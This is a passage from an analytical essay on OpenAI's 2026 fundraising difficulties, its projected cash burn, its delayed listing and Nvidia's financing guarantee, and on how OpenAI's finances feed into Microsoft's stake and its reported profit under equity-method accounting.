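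The sell-off weakened OpenAI's position. In September the company was seeking $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. In October it cut the valuation to $1.25 trillion and then the target to about $20 billion, after some investors reduced their commitments because AI shares were falling. If falling share prices make it harder for OpenAI to raise money, investors have more reason to doubt that it can meet its contracts, which could push its suppliers' shares down further.

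Reports differ on how much OpenAI has raised. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) gave $11 billion on November 6. *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) relayed a CNBC figure of $15 billion on November 12. *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) cited a December 1 Financial Times report that put the total at about $11 billion and said OpenAI had given investors more time to commit. The Financial Times figure is probably the better one because it is the most recent and came from several people familiar with the fundraising. CNBC may have counted commitments that were not yet binding.

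Investors objected mainly to OpenAI's valuation, and then to how much cash it needs, according to The News International's *OpenAI's struggles come to the surface* (2026). One financial adviser told the Financial Times that no wealthy clients had shown interest.

Shilov (2026) reported in *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* that OpenAI expects to spend $278 billion more than it takes in through 2030. That averages about $56 billion a year over five years, and at that rate $11 billion would last about ten weeks. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment in February, so the company wasn't about to run out of money. But it will need several more rounds of that size, or one very large share offering.

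OpenAI has delayed its offering and now plans to list in the first half of 2027, according to Faisal. Anthropic listed first, in November, and raised more than $100 billion, which showed that the stock market can supply money on the scale OpenAI needs. But Anthropic was valued at $1.5 trillion, below the $2 trillion investors had first expected, and that made OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation harder to defend.

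Lenders may also want more than OpenAI's promise to pay. *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* (Patrizio, 2026) reports that Nvidia offered to guarantee part of the financing for an OpenAI data centre in Ohio, then cut the proposed amount from as much as $250 billion to less than $120 billion. Lenders wouldn't normally need a guarantee that large if they were confident the tenant could pay.

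### Whether wider sales make OpenAI a safer customer

The best counterargument is that the April agreement gave OpenAI more ways to earn the money it owes. Its annualised revenue rose from $20 billion at the start of the year to about $50 billion by September. The July presentation also projected a smaller cash shortfall than before despite higher planned computing spending, so OpenAI must have expected its income to rise by even more.

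Selling on AWS probably helped, but it can't explain much of that growth by September. The models had been on general sale there for only three months, and ChatGPT and OpenAI's direct sales were growing anyway. Also, OpenAI prepared the presentation for investors.

Suppose OpenAI sells an extra $100 of model access through other clouds, spends $50 on running the models and owes Microsoft $20. It keeps $30, before the cloud takes its cut. At that rate, an extra $10 billion of sales a year would leave OpenAI with $3 billion, or about 5% of the average annual shortfall. Once OpenAI reached the cap on its payments to Microsoft, the same sales would leave it with $5 billion. Either amount would help, but OpenAI would still depend mainly on investors. Wider sales may help more by persuading those investors that large companies will buy from OpenAI wherever they keep their data.

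For Microsoft, wider sales also raise the value of its stake. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, 25% of OpenAI is worth about $312 billion, compared with roughly $135 billion in October 2025. OpenAI's valuation has risen by about $400 billion since its spring funding round, which adds around $100 billion to Microsoft's stake, close to the $97 billion that the cap could cost Microsoft if OpenAI meets its goals. Very little of the increase can be traced to the April terms, though, and the $1.25 trillion valuation is based on the price investors paid in November for less than 1% of the company.

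Microsoft's stake in OpenAI offsets some of its loss when customers move to AWS, but it would add to Microsoft's losses if OpenAI couldn't pay for its computing. Microsoft would then lose those payments and much of the stake's value at the same time, and probably some of its revenue share. Oracle would lose only the payments, but it has far less other income to absorb the loss.

### OpenAI in Microsoft's profit

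The $312 billion doesn't appear in Microsoft's profit. Microsoft uses the equity method, under which an investor records its share of the other company's profits and losses and ignores most changes in market value. If OpenAI lost $10 billion in a quarter, a 25% owner would record a loss of about $2.5 billion before tax, even if OpenAI's valuation had doubled.

Microsoft's investments in OpenAI added $207 million to its net income in the September quarter, after reducing it by $3.09 billion a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026). That $3.3 billion swing accounts for 37% of the $8.9 billion increase in Microsoft's net income. Excluding OpenAI, net income rose 18% instead of 32%.

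Microsoft could record the gain even though OpenAI was losing money. When a company sells new shares at a high price, an existing owner's percentage shrinks, but the company has much more cash. Under the equity method, the owner can record a gain if its smaller share of the company's net assets is worth more than its old one. Such gains may have outweighed Microsoft's share of OpenAI's losses that quarter. They depend on new investors continuing to pay high prices, so a failed funding round could reduce Microsoft's reported profit well before OpenAI missed a payment to Azure.
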